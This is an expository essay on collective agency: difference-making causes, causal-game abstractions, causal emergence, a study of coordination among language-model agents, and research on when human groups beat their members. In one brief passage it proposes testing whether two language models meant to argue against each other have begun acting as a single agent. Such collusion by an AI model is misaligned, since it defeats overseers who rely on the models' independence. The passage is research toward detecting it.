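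Suppose instead that Vera founded the company and the lawyers will sign if and only if she votes yes. The vote is seven to two again, with Vera in the majority. Her vote makes the difference, not the majority, because if she had changed her mind there would still have been a six-to-three majority but no signature. The individual explanation excludes the collective one, which List and Menzies call upwards exclusion. The minutes of this meeting could be identical to those of the first, so deciding between the explanations takes evidence about what would have happened if people had voted differently.

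List and Menzies conclude that whether causes at two levels exclude each other depends on the facts about each system. Kim had treated the exclusion principle as true by definition.

Their main example from science is Richard Andersen's work at Caltech on monkeys' intentions to reach. His team recorded neurons in a brain area that plans reaching and used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The team used average firing rates, which can be the same for very different sequences of firing. So if another sequence with the same average would have led to the same reach, the intention, rather than the exact sequence, made the difference. The predictions make this plausible, but recording neurons gives weaker evidence than changing their firing and seeing whether the monkey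 still reaches for the same target.

### Did nobody's vote cause the merger?

In the original case, the difference-making account has the uncomfortable result that none of the seven votes for the merger was a cause of it. Each of those voters could truthfully tell an angry shareholder that their own vote made no difference.

Some legal scholars avoid this with a test that counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Vera and any four of her allies form a sufficient set, but the four alone do not, so her vote counts as a cause. The same is true of each of the other six yes votes. This test seems better than List and Menzies's for deciding who shares responsibility, while theirs seems better for deciding what would have to change to stop the merger.

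Ned Hall argued in 2004 that "cause" can mean either something that produces an effect or something the effect depends on. Kim thought of causes as producing their effects, as votes seem to do when lawyers count and act on them. The signing also depended on there being a majority. If Hall is right, the individual and collective explanations can both be true of the original vote, because one is about what produced the signing and the other is about what it depended on. In that case, List and Menzies have shown that a collective fact can be a cause in one legitimate sense, but downwards exclusion is not a good reason to think the seven directors had no part in what happened.

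### Individuals below, holism above

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use robustness to reconcile individualism and holism. They accept that political phenomena result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, so they are individualists about what exists. But they argue that describing the individuals sometimes misses the property that explains the outcome, and that a collective explanation is then required, not merely convenient.

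Their conditions are roughly that researchers can describe the system at both levels, that many arrangements of individuals can realise the same group-level property, and that the group-level regularity holds whichever of those arrangements occurs. The last condition matters most. In the case of Vera the founder, researchers can describe the board perfectly well and a majority can form in many ways, but a majority no longer leads to a signature if it leaves her out.

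List and Spiekermann draw examples from research on ethnic conflict, social networks and international relations. It is well known in international relations that democracies rarely fight one another. If this would hold whoever was in office, a detailed account of two presidents' conversations is too specific to explain why their countries stayed at peace, just as "crimson" is too specific to explain the pigeon's peck. But if the peace in some crisis depended on one president's unusual patience, the explanation should include that president. The same political scientist could give a collective explanation of the general pattern and an individual explanation of the crisis.

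This is a fairly mild holism. The *Introduction* to the collection *Levels of Explanation* says that the view that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level has gradually become orthodox among philosophers of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* separates holists' claim that social science cannot do without collective explanations from their claim that purely collective explanations do not always need microfoundations. List and Spiekermann support the first claim well. Someone could accept it and still insist on microfoundations, as in the weakest of the individualist positions that Ylikoski distinguished.

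### How would anyone know that a regularity is robust?

Individualists have a good reason to insist on individual explanations. A collective explanation is better only if the regularity it relies on would survive changes in the individuals, and this is hard to know without knowing how the individuals produce it. In the bank run example, a rule about rumours and bank failures can stop working once a government guarantees deposits. A regularity can also look robust for a very long time before it fails.

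In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low since 1861. Almost the entire workforce and most firms had changed over that period. In the 1960s some economists and governments came to think they could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that workers who came to expect inflation would ask for higher wages to make up for it, so the fall in unemployment would not last. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high in many countries.

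This counts against the earlier suggestion that a central banker may need only the half-way explanation of inflation. The regularity had lasted nearly a century as the individuals changed, but it broke down when their expectations changed, and reasoning about individuals had revealed this weakness in advance. Robert Lucas generalised the point in 1976, arguing that when a government changes its policy, people may change the behaviour that produced the regularity the policy relied on. Van Bouwel links the philosophers' dispute to the arguments about microfoundations that followed in the 1980s.

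The democratic peace has the same difficulty. In 1993, Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett compared two explanations for it. The first was that democracies bring habits of compromise to their disputes with each other. The second was that democratic leaders have to win over legislatures and voters before they can attack, which makes going to war slow and difficult. Maoz and Russett found some support for both, and more consistent support for the first. The explanations give different predictions for a country whose politicians are used to compromise but whose president can order an attack without anyone's approval. Until researchers know which mechanism is at work, they can't say with much confidence whether the democratic peace covers that country.

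Holists have two replies. First, a mechanism does not have to consist of individuals. Someone might explain how a board's approval leads to a merger by tracing the decision through the legal department, the regulator and the bank, and that could be enough to show where the process might fail. Second, if every regularity were unreliable until someone found its mechanism at the level below, regularities about people would be unreliable until someone explained them in terms of neurons. Few individualists would accept that, because people often predict each other well without knowing anything about neurons.

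Explanations in terms of individuals do not automatically hold up better either. Many of the economic models built after Lucas's criticism represented all the households in a country as a single typical household. These models had microfoundations of a sort, but a model with only one depositor cannot have a bank run, because a run involves depositors rushing to withdraw before others do. Such models left out the relations between people that individualists themselves include.

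It makes sense to ask for a mechanism when someone wants to apply a regularity in new conditions, but needing one there doesn't show that the collective explanation was false in the old conditions. How much detail is enough depends on how the conditions are likely to change, and no general argument about levels of explanation can settle that.

These arguments also leave open whether any group is an agent. An unemployment rate may make a difference to crime without being an agent. List and Menzies do answer one part of Rupert's objection. Suppose other sailors on the Palau had sighted other landmarks and found the same position, and the navigator would then have ordered the same turn. In that case the position fix made the difference to the turn, rather than any particular sailor's sighting. Rupert can reply that the fix is a cross on a chart, and that nobody needs to call it the team's belief.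 To answer him, a defender of group minds would have to show that treating the team as a believer correctly predicts what happens when someone interferes with it, for example by giving one sailor a false bearing. Causal abstraction, a method for checking a simple model of a system against interventions on its parts, makes this kind of test more exact.

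## Formal tests for a collective agent

Whether a group acts like a single agent depends partly on how it would respond if someone interfered with its members. Researchers can model the group as one rational agent and see whether the model predicts the effects of such interference. They can also measure whether a description of the whole contains information that descriptions of the parts lack.

### Causal games

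Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. They leave out the shared intentions that Bratman and Searle discuss, and do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency.

Formal tests for a collective agent can use causal games, which are diagrams of what affects what when some of the variables are decisions. Suppose a shop owner sets the price of soup based on the weather. The weather and the price affect sales, and sales affect her profit. The price is a decision, the weather and sales are chance variables, and profit is what she wants. A second layer of the diagram contains the rule behind each variable. The rule behind the price is her pricing policy, and the rule behind sales is how customers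 respond to the weather and the price. An experimenter can change one rule and see whether another changes in response. For example, if customers stop caring about the price, the owner will probably adopt a new policy.

A decision rule belongs to an agent with a certain goal if, in all circumstances, no other rule would do better on average, given the rules behind everything else. This condition is too weak on its own, because even a stone would count as an agent with no preferences, for which any behaviour is equally good. For a *non-trivial* agent, Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also require that the decision rule differ between at least two sets of circumstances. An owner who charges £5 on cold days and £4 on warm ones reacts to the weather, but she doesn't meet this requirement if she would keep that policy whatever her customers did.

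### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

To treat a group as one agent, a researcher needs a second, simpler game in which a single decision replaces several. The researcher also needs a way to translate outcomes ($\tau$) and interventions ($\omega$) from the detailed game to the simple one. The simple game is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\big(\text{Detailed}(y)\big) = \text{Simple}\big(\omega(y)\big).$$

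On the left, the researcher intervenes on the members and translates the result. On the right, she translates the intervention first and applies it to the simple model. She should get the same result either way, including when she does not intervene. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible intervention on the simple model corresponds to an intervention she could make on the members.

Two people can have the same goal and still fail this test. Suppose Nina and Raj want to meet. They each get 1 point if they both go to the café, 2 if they both go to the park, and nothing if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the café, neither gains by going to the park alone, so they may both end up at the café. A single agent who controlled both of them would always choose the park, so the one-agent model leaves out something the pair might do. If each instead assumed the other would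 adapt, they would both go to the park, and the pair would pass.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups cannot be non-trivial agents. Suppose the simple game is a strong abstraction and two further conditions hold:

- The members' decision rules never change, whatever happens to the other rules.
- The simple game keeps every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends.

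Then the group is not a non-trivial agent. The group's policy is a translation of its members' rules, so it cannot adapt if none of them does. The second condition is needed because a policy can seem to change when it has not. Suppose a firm's clerks always order umbrellas in heavy rain and never in drizzle, but a simple model of the firm records both as "wet". If heavy rain becomes more common, the firm will order umbrellas on more of its wet days. Its policy will seem to have changed, although every clerk is following the same rule as before.

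Researchers can use this result to rule out a group agent without testing every possible goal. But it doesn't apply to groups whose members adapt to each other, which are the groups people most often suspect of being agents.

### The actor and the critic

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. An actor-critic system divides this work between an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's objective is to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic's objective is to make accurate estimates, so neither has the objective of getting a high reward.

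Suppose such a system chooses between two delivery routes, and its reward is a tip. The first route gets the parcel there on time 20% of the time, and the second 70%. Customers tip for 90% of on-time deliveries and 10% of late ones. An accurate critic will estimate the chance of a tip as $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$ for the first route and 0.66 for the second, so the actor chooses the second. Now suppose an experimenter swaps the tipping rates, so that customers tip for 10% of on-time deliveries and 90% of late ones. The critic's estimates become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the first route.

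A model with one agent that wants tips predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction and its agent maximises the reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model in 2023 without showing why it was legitimate. The model matters because a standard method for reading incentives from these diagrams suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence whether parcels arrive on time. The pair does have that incentive, which someone examining the parts separately could miss.

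However, the one-agent model has nothing that corresponds to the critic. If someone rewarded the critic for being wrong, the actor would start choosing the route that earned fewer tips, and the model could not represent the cause. So the pair behaves like one agent when the experimenter changes the routes or the tips, but not under every intervention.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's benefit was

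$$aq - bq^2 - dQ^2,$$

where $q$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the total for all five countries. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ differed between citizens. The researchers reduced citizens' taste for pollution (the number $a$) by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict each country's pollution with a model in which the country was a single agent whose benefit had the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 sets of changes how to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the country, and the researchers tested it on 500 others.

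They compared three voting rules:

- **VCG** (for the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves). Citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Payments between citizens make it in everyone's interest to be honest.
- **Median voting.** The country adopts the middle one of the levels its citizens want.
- **Random dictator.** The country follows the preferences of one citizen, whom it picks at random.

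The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its level before the change. For the random dictator, that level was the average over many draws.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result was guaranteed in principle. Adding up the citizens' benefits gives a formula of the same form, so under this rule each country is exactly equivalent to one agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more informative because it had no such guarantee. But the citizens voted on a single quantity, so their preferred levels lay on one scale, as in the case where the majority agrees with the middle judge. The simulation therefore included nothing like the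 contract case, in which majorities on connected questions contradict each other.

Under the random dictator rule, the country is about as coherent as an agent can be after any particular draw, because it does exactly what one person wants. The one-agent model failed because it had to give a single answer for a country whose goals changed with every draw. A model that included the draw might have done better. Jørgensen and colleagues take the result to show how difficult it is to learn a translation for this rule.

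All of these citizens followed a formula. Jørgensen and colleagues only propose applying the test to language-model agents, for instance to check whether two models meant to argue against each other have started to act as a single agent.

### Can a coarse description be more informative?

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares detailed and coarse descriptions of the same system using a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we put the system into each of its possible states equally often and record which state comes next. Effective information is the average amount by which knowing the starting state reduces uncertainty about the next state. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

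His simplest examples have several states that change into one another at random and one state that never changes. In a version with four states, three clerks share an office phone. Every hour, the clerk who has it gives it to one of the three at random, possibly keeping it. If the phone is locked in a drawer, it stays there.

If an experimenter starts the phone in each of the four places equally often, it is equally likely to be in any of them an hour later, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that it started in the drawer removes all 2 bits. Learning that it started with a particular clerk still leaves three equally likely places, or $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so this removes only about 0.42. The average is

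$$\frac{2 + 3\,(2 - \log_2 3)}{4} \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

If we merge the three clerks into one state, the phone is either "with a clerk" or "in the drawer". Each state always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. With seven clerks, the detailed description has only a little over half a bit, and this approaches zero as more clerks are added, while the coarse description still has 1 bit. Hoel compares causal emergence to an error-correcting code, which gets a message across a noisy line by treating many signals as equivalent. It also resembles List and Menzies's idea of a difference-making cause, because which clerk has the phone makes no difference to whether it stays in circulation.

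One objection is that the result depends on how the states are grouped. Grouping the third clerk with the drawer, and the other two clerks together, gives a coarse description with only 0.08 bits. A fairly good answer is that this grouping has no reliable rule of its own, because what happens after "third clerk or drawer" depends on which of them it was. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) accepts a grouping only if, among other things, the coarse description can reproduce the detailed system's coarse behaviour. Hoel's revised theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) also discards groupings that are inconsistent with the underlying behaviour.

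The result also depends on the choice of interventions, and this objection is harder to answer. The experimenter starts the phone in the drawer a quarter of the time in the detailed calculation, but half the time in the coarse one. If she also starts it in the drawer half the time in the detailed calculation, and with each clerk a sixth of the time, the detailed description has exactly 1 bit too. It scored lower only because she tested the unpredictable states more often. In general, merging states cannot add information if the interventions are the same at both levels.

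The computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly objected that the coarse description has no advantage if each state is weighted by how often it actually occurs. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this for effective information as a whole, but replies that this weighting produces mutual information, which is not traditionally a measure of causation. Hoel compares his method to a randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments instead of observing who takes them. The comparison supports intervening but doesn't justify equal weighting, since people who design trials still have to choose how many patients get each dose. In 2025 Hoel acknowledged criticism of the equal weighting. His revised theory can credit several levels of description at once, but its calculations still weight all the states at a given level equally.

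Effective information also does not measure goals. The phone system shows causal emergence, though nobody would call it an agent. A high score is at most a reason to explain a group's behavior at the group level.

### Ten language models guess a number

Christoph Riedl studied groups of language models using a different measure of information, which divides the information that two sources carry about something into three kinds. Information is redundant if either source would provide it, as with two thermometers in the same room, unique if only one of them would, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For example, if a stairwell light has a switch at each end, you can't tell whether the light is on from the position of one switch, but you can from the positions of both.

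In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. "Synergy" in this sense differs from performance above a baseline, so a group can carry plenty of synergistic information and still do its job badly.

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the guesses added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know each other's guesses or the group's size. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond to "too high" in the same way, the next total may be too low, and the group can alternate between the two indefinitely. The group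 does better if some agents adjust more than others.

The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the plain condition received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, each agent received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

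One of his tests compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is the information that one quantity carries about another, the score is

$$I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive score means that the group's error gives more information about the next round than the individual contributions do when each is measured separately and the results are added. A second test checks pairs of agents for synergistic information. Riedl compared the scores with scores from shuffled data, which should contain no real coordination.

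On the first test, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. But when Riedl pooled the groups, the evidence was very strong in every condition. On the second test, about 32% of individual groups were significant. The groups as a whole therefore show good evidence of synergistic information, but the first test would be a poor way to decide whether any particular group had it.

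A group could also score positively on the first test even if its agents ignored each other. The feedback depends only on the total, so the total could predict the next round better than the individual guesses do. Riedl therefore also used a baseline of simulated agents that just halve the remaining range after each round. The first test still gave positive scores, but only the groups told to think about others passed a stricter version of the second test.

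In those groups, unlike in the other two conditions, the guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error. But they predicted it hardly any better than the guesses of the best pair among the three. Riedl concluded that these groups were stable because their agents were aligned in pairs, not because of some structure that existed only in larger sets.

The success rate did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergistic nor redundant information predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to do better. Riedl takes this to mean that a group's members need to share an aim and contribute different things. He does not claim that the groups outperformed a single agent, and he warns against reading synergistic information as a sign of sophisticated thinking.

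Four other models all passed the pooled version of the second test, but only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 passed the pooled version of the first. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed the pooled version of the first, although its groups solved the game more often than the other three models' groups. Riedl and Rosas point out that the theory does not specify what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to measure redundancy, so claims of emergence hold only relative to those choices.

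Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so he can attribute differences between the conditions to the prompts. But he did not interfere with individual agents during a game. An experimenter could force one agent to guess 50 every time and see whether the others compensated. Even in that test, agents that merely followed the feedback would lower their guesses, so the group would seem to be aiming at the target even if no agent had considered the others.

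### Does a successful prediction show that the agent exists?

A valid abstraction has to agree with the detailed model wherever it applies, so it can't show that an account of the members leaves anything out. It can show that, for a certain range of interventions, a researcher can ignore the members and still get the right answer. This partly answers Rupert, who could object that few theories of groups predict as well as theories of people do, but it doesn't answer his complaint that a group's beliefs would add nothing to the causes already at work.

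A model can also predict well by treating things as agents when they are not. In 1953 Milton Friedman pointed out that we can predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf deliberately tries to get as much sunlight as it can. He considered this a good hypothesis even though he did not think that leaves deliberate.

Jørgensen and colleagues also note that behaviour does not generally reveal a unique goal. If two goals predict everything a company does equally well, we cannot tell from its behaviour which one it has. This is also true of individual people, so it is not a special reason to doubt that groups have goals. But with people we have other evidence, including what we know about how brains work and our own experience of wanting things.

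How much a successful prediction proves depends on what counts as having a belief or a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, so on his view a group that passes the test has beliefs. Pettit would usually reach the same conclusion. Moen, who regards group agents as useful fictions, would say that we should expect a useful fiction to predict well. The three could agree about every result in the simulation and still disagree about whether the countries had goals.

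A failed prediction is easier to interpret. If a firm that supposedly wants only profit keeps selling a product after a tax makes it unprofitable, all three should give up that model of the firm.

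## When human groups do better than their members

A group can act like a single agent and still do badly at its task. A crowd can answer a question better than most of its members, even if they never speak to one another and nobody would call the crowd an agent. Some of the benefit of numbers comes simply from combining many answers, so before crediting a group's success to discussion, we should work out how well its members could have done just by voting or averaging their guesses.

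### Voting

Condorcet's jury theorem is about votes on questions with two possible answers. Suppose three engineers vote on whether a bridge is safe. Each has a 0.6 chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its chance is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.$$

With 101 such engineers, the chance is about 98%. The vote beats the average member, but it beats the best member only because the engineers are equally good. If their chances were 80%, 60% and 60%, the majority would be right 74% of the time, more often than the average engineer (67%) but less often than the best one.

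Now suppose the engineers all read the same inspection report, which is right 70% of the time. Each engineer is right 75% of the time when the report is right and 25% of the time when it is wrong, which is still 60% overall. A majority of three is right 63.75% of the time, barely less than before. But a majority of a thousand engineers would be right only about 70% of the time, because it would nearly always agree with the report.

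Adding voters can make a group less accurate. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2018), whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), considered committees that face mostly easy questions and a few surprisingly hard ones, which most members get wrong. If 60% of the questions are easy, and each member gets 90% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right, one member answers 72% of all the questions correctly and a majority of five answers 76%. A very large committee gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every hard one wrong, so its score falls towards 60%.

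Correlated information can have the same effect. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) presents two simple models in which individuals have several cues. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the environments. A large group almost always follows a misleading shared cue, while a small group's decisions vary enough to avoid it some of the time.

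### Averaging guesses

To estimate a quantity such as a weight or a price, people can average their guesses instead of voting. Francis Galton's 1907 article, which Boucher and colleagues call perhaps the most cited early reference in the field, describes a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Nearly 800 people entered, and the middle guess was within 1% of the correct weight.

An identity explains part of this success. If the guesses are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, their average is $c$ and the true value is $\theta$, then

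$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-c)^2.$$

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. Suppose three people guess 90, 100 and 140, and the true value is 100. The crowd's guess is the average, 110.

| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the crowd's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 400 |
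| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Average | 567 | 467 |

The crowd's squared error is 567 − 467 = 100. The crowd does much better than the average member, but the person who guessed 100 does better than the crowd, and the person who guessed 90 does just as well.

The identity holds for any set of guesses, so a crowd whose members disagree at all will beat its average member on this measure, however badly informed they are. Beating the average member is therefore not evidence that the group is wise. More diversity does not always make a crowd more accurate, either. If a fourth person guesses 180, diversity rises from 467 to 1,269, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 100 to 756, because the average individual squared error increases by more than diversity does.

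### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). They compared a mixed team with a team of the best individual performers, which is usually harder to beat than the average member.

A small example shows how the mixed team can win. Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and each solver starts from one of them at random. Ann can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but can't improve on 3. Ben can get from 3 to 4 but can't improve on 1 or 2. Working alone, Ann averages 3.75 points and Ben averages 2.75. Two people who both think like Ann still average 3.75 because they both get stuck at 3, but Ann and Ben together always reach 4 because Ben can improve on the solution where Ann gets stuck.

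Hong and Page's theorem generalises the example. It assumes that:

- solvers never make a solution worse;
- no solver always finds the best solution;
- for every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can improve it;
- one type of solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page showed that, under certain conditions, a random team of a suitable size drawn from a large enough pool will almost certainly beat a team of the same size made up of the pool's best individuals. The best individuals in such a pool are all copies of the same solver, while a large enough random team includes every type. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best solvers were similar but not identical. The solvers searched for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, and random teams of ten beat the ten best solvers by about two points out of 100.

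In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulations. She pointed out that the theorem needed a further assumption, that no two solutions have the same value. She argued that the corrected theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, since copies of one person obviously get stuck where that person does. She also thought that randomness, not diversity, explained the simulation results.

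Page replied in 2015 that the theorem was a proper use of mathematics, because it identifies conditions under which diversity matters more than ability. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that the repair was minor and that a result can be useful even if it looks obvious afterwards. Daniel Singer defended the simulations in 2019 by arguing that random selection helps because it produces a team with different methods. In the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues changed the simulated problems so that nearby solutions had similar values, as they often do in real problems. This change could reverse Hong and Page's result, so that teams of the best solvers outperformed randomly selected ones.

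Thompson seems right that the theorem gives an employer little reason to expect a mixed team to win, since ten excellent applicants are not ten copies of one person. Her complaint that the theorem is obvious is less convincing, because people overlook the point when they rank applicants one by one. A bigger limitation is that the model's solvers recognise every improvement at once and spend no time talking, which leaves out most of what can go wrong in a meeting.

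### Groups that beat their best member

Patrick Laughlin and colleagues gave real groups a problem on which interaction clearly helped. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), ten letters stood for the ten digits, and participants had to work out the code. On each trial they proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, made a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was right. A clever equation can save several trials. For example, the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so anyone who asks for the sum of all ten letters learns which letters stand for 4 and 5.

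Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. This is a much stronger result than beating the average member, because the experimenters could pick the best individual after seeing how everyone had done. Pairs did no better than two people working alone, as Scientific American reported, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006) likewise found in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* that groups of three beat the best of three individuals at cryptarithmetic, in which letters again stand for digits.

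According to ScienceBlog's *groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, Laughlin put the groups' success down to their ability to find and adopt correct responses, reject wrong ones and process information well. The task suits these abilities because a member who spots a contradiction can prove it to the others in a few seconds, even if that member isn't confident or popular. One member can also think of the equation while another works out what the answer implies, much as in Lorge and Solomon's model of problems with several stages. So the groups can succeed without any ability beyond what their members have and can pass on to each other.

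The experimenters counted trials, which makes sense if each trial is expensive, as a laboratory test might be. But this count leaves out the fact that a group of three uses three people's time on every trial it discusses.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Groups do much worse when the right answer depends on facts that only one member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided that candidate's good points among the members, fewer than a quarter did, although each group still had all the facts between them.

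A discussion may not help when a group faces a hidden profile. Suppose a committee of three is choosing between Ames and Boyd. Every member knows all four of Boyd's strengths, but Ames has six, and each member knows a different two of them. Each member therefore arrives with four points for Boyd and two for Ames, although the full count favours Ames by six to four.

Suppose each member has a 0.3 chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to all three then has a probability of $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 0.66, of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a probability of 0.3. On average, the discussion will bring out 2.6 of Boyd's strengths and only 1.8 of Ames's, so it will probably confirm the members' mistake. Stasser and Titus used this reasoning to explain their results. The same formula gives the chance that at least one member solves a puzzle, but here it works against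 the group.

Longer discussion doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2003 Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt had individuals form a preference from some of the facts, then gave them all the facts. Many still chose the wrong option, because they gave more weight to facts that supported their initial preference.

Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more shared than unshared information, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared information tended to make better decisions.

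Groups given full information show what hidden-profile groups could have achieved. Hidden-profile groups often do little or no better than their own members did before they met, even though that is an easier baseline to beat. The fact that a group can do what none of its members could do alone therefore doesn't mean that it usually does.

### The costs of working together

The psychologist Ivan Steiner summarised such failures in 1972 by saying that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that eight men pulling a rope together exerted about half the force expected from their separate pulls. They may have pulled at different moments, or each may have pulled less hard. In 1974 Alan Ingham and colleagues tested blindfolded people who wrongly believed that others were pulling behind them. They pulled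 less hard than when they thought they were alone. Poor coordination could not explain this, because nobody else was pulling.

Process losses explain why groups often fall short but not why they sometimes succeed. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues suspected that success depends on the task's complexity, so they chose a task whose complexity they could adjust. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

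First, 1,200 people did some of these tasks alone. Later, 828 of them did five more, at different levels of complexity, either alone or in groups of three that communicated by text. For each group, the researchers took three people who had worked alone. They compared the group with one of the three picked at random and with whichever of them had been the best scorer, the fastest or the most efficient (score divided by time taken) in the first phase.

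| Measure | Groups on the simplest tasks | Groups on the most complex task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Better than a random individual, worse than the best scorer | The same |
| Speed | No faster than a random individual | As fast as the fastest individual |
| Efficiency | Worse than the most efficient individual | Better than the most efficient individual |

This baseline is easier to beat than Laughlin's, because the person who scored best in the first phase won't always score best in the second. Even so, the groups beat that person only on efficiency, not on scores, and only when the task was complex.

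The groups produced a first solution sooner than individuals did, and on complex tasks they also reached their best solution sooner. But they kept exploring for longer after finding it, and took longer to agree to submit. These delays were about the same at every level of complexity, while the time saved grew as tasks became more complex, so groups had the advantage on harder tasks. Groups also failed to submit their best solution about 14% of the time, compared with 6% for the best scorers. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest giving one member the power to end the discussion and saving the best solution so that the group can return to it.

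The researchers measured elapsed time. Three people who finish as fast as the fastest individual use three times as much labour, which matters to an employer who has other work for two of them.

Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the finding in *Better together?* and got the opposite result. Their participants did a version of the same task online, but group members could see and talk to one another. Working together helped on the simple version and hurt on the complex one. The reason may be that video calls demand more effort than text, as the researchers had thought possible, but the evidence is thin. They had aimed for 152 participants and used data from 85. Only 21 people worked in groups of three at each level of complexity, so each comparison rested on seven groups. Their complex version was also much easier than the hardest one in the 2021 study.

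The way a group reaches its decision also matters. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together*, Meslec (2014) had 333 students rank 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. Groups that chose their own decision rule did slightly worse on average than their best member. Groups that had learned, through an analogy, a rule of identifying the best contribution did about three points better on average than their best member. Results varied by nine or ten points within each condition, so many groups that had learned this rule still did worse than their best member.

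### Twenty tasks instead of one

A study of a single task can support almost any conclusion about groups, depending on the task. Laughlin's problems favour groups, for example, while hidden profiles do not. Most experiments use just one or a few tasks, so Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, described 102 tasks from earlier research on 24 scales, such as how creative a task is and whether people can divide it up. They chose 20 of these tasks, made three versions of each and had 1,231 people do them alone, in threes or in sixes. They then compared each group with a random member and the best member of an equally large set of people working alone.

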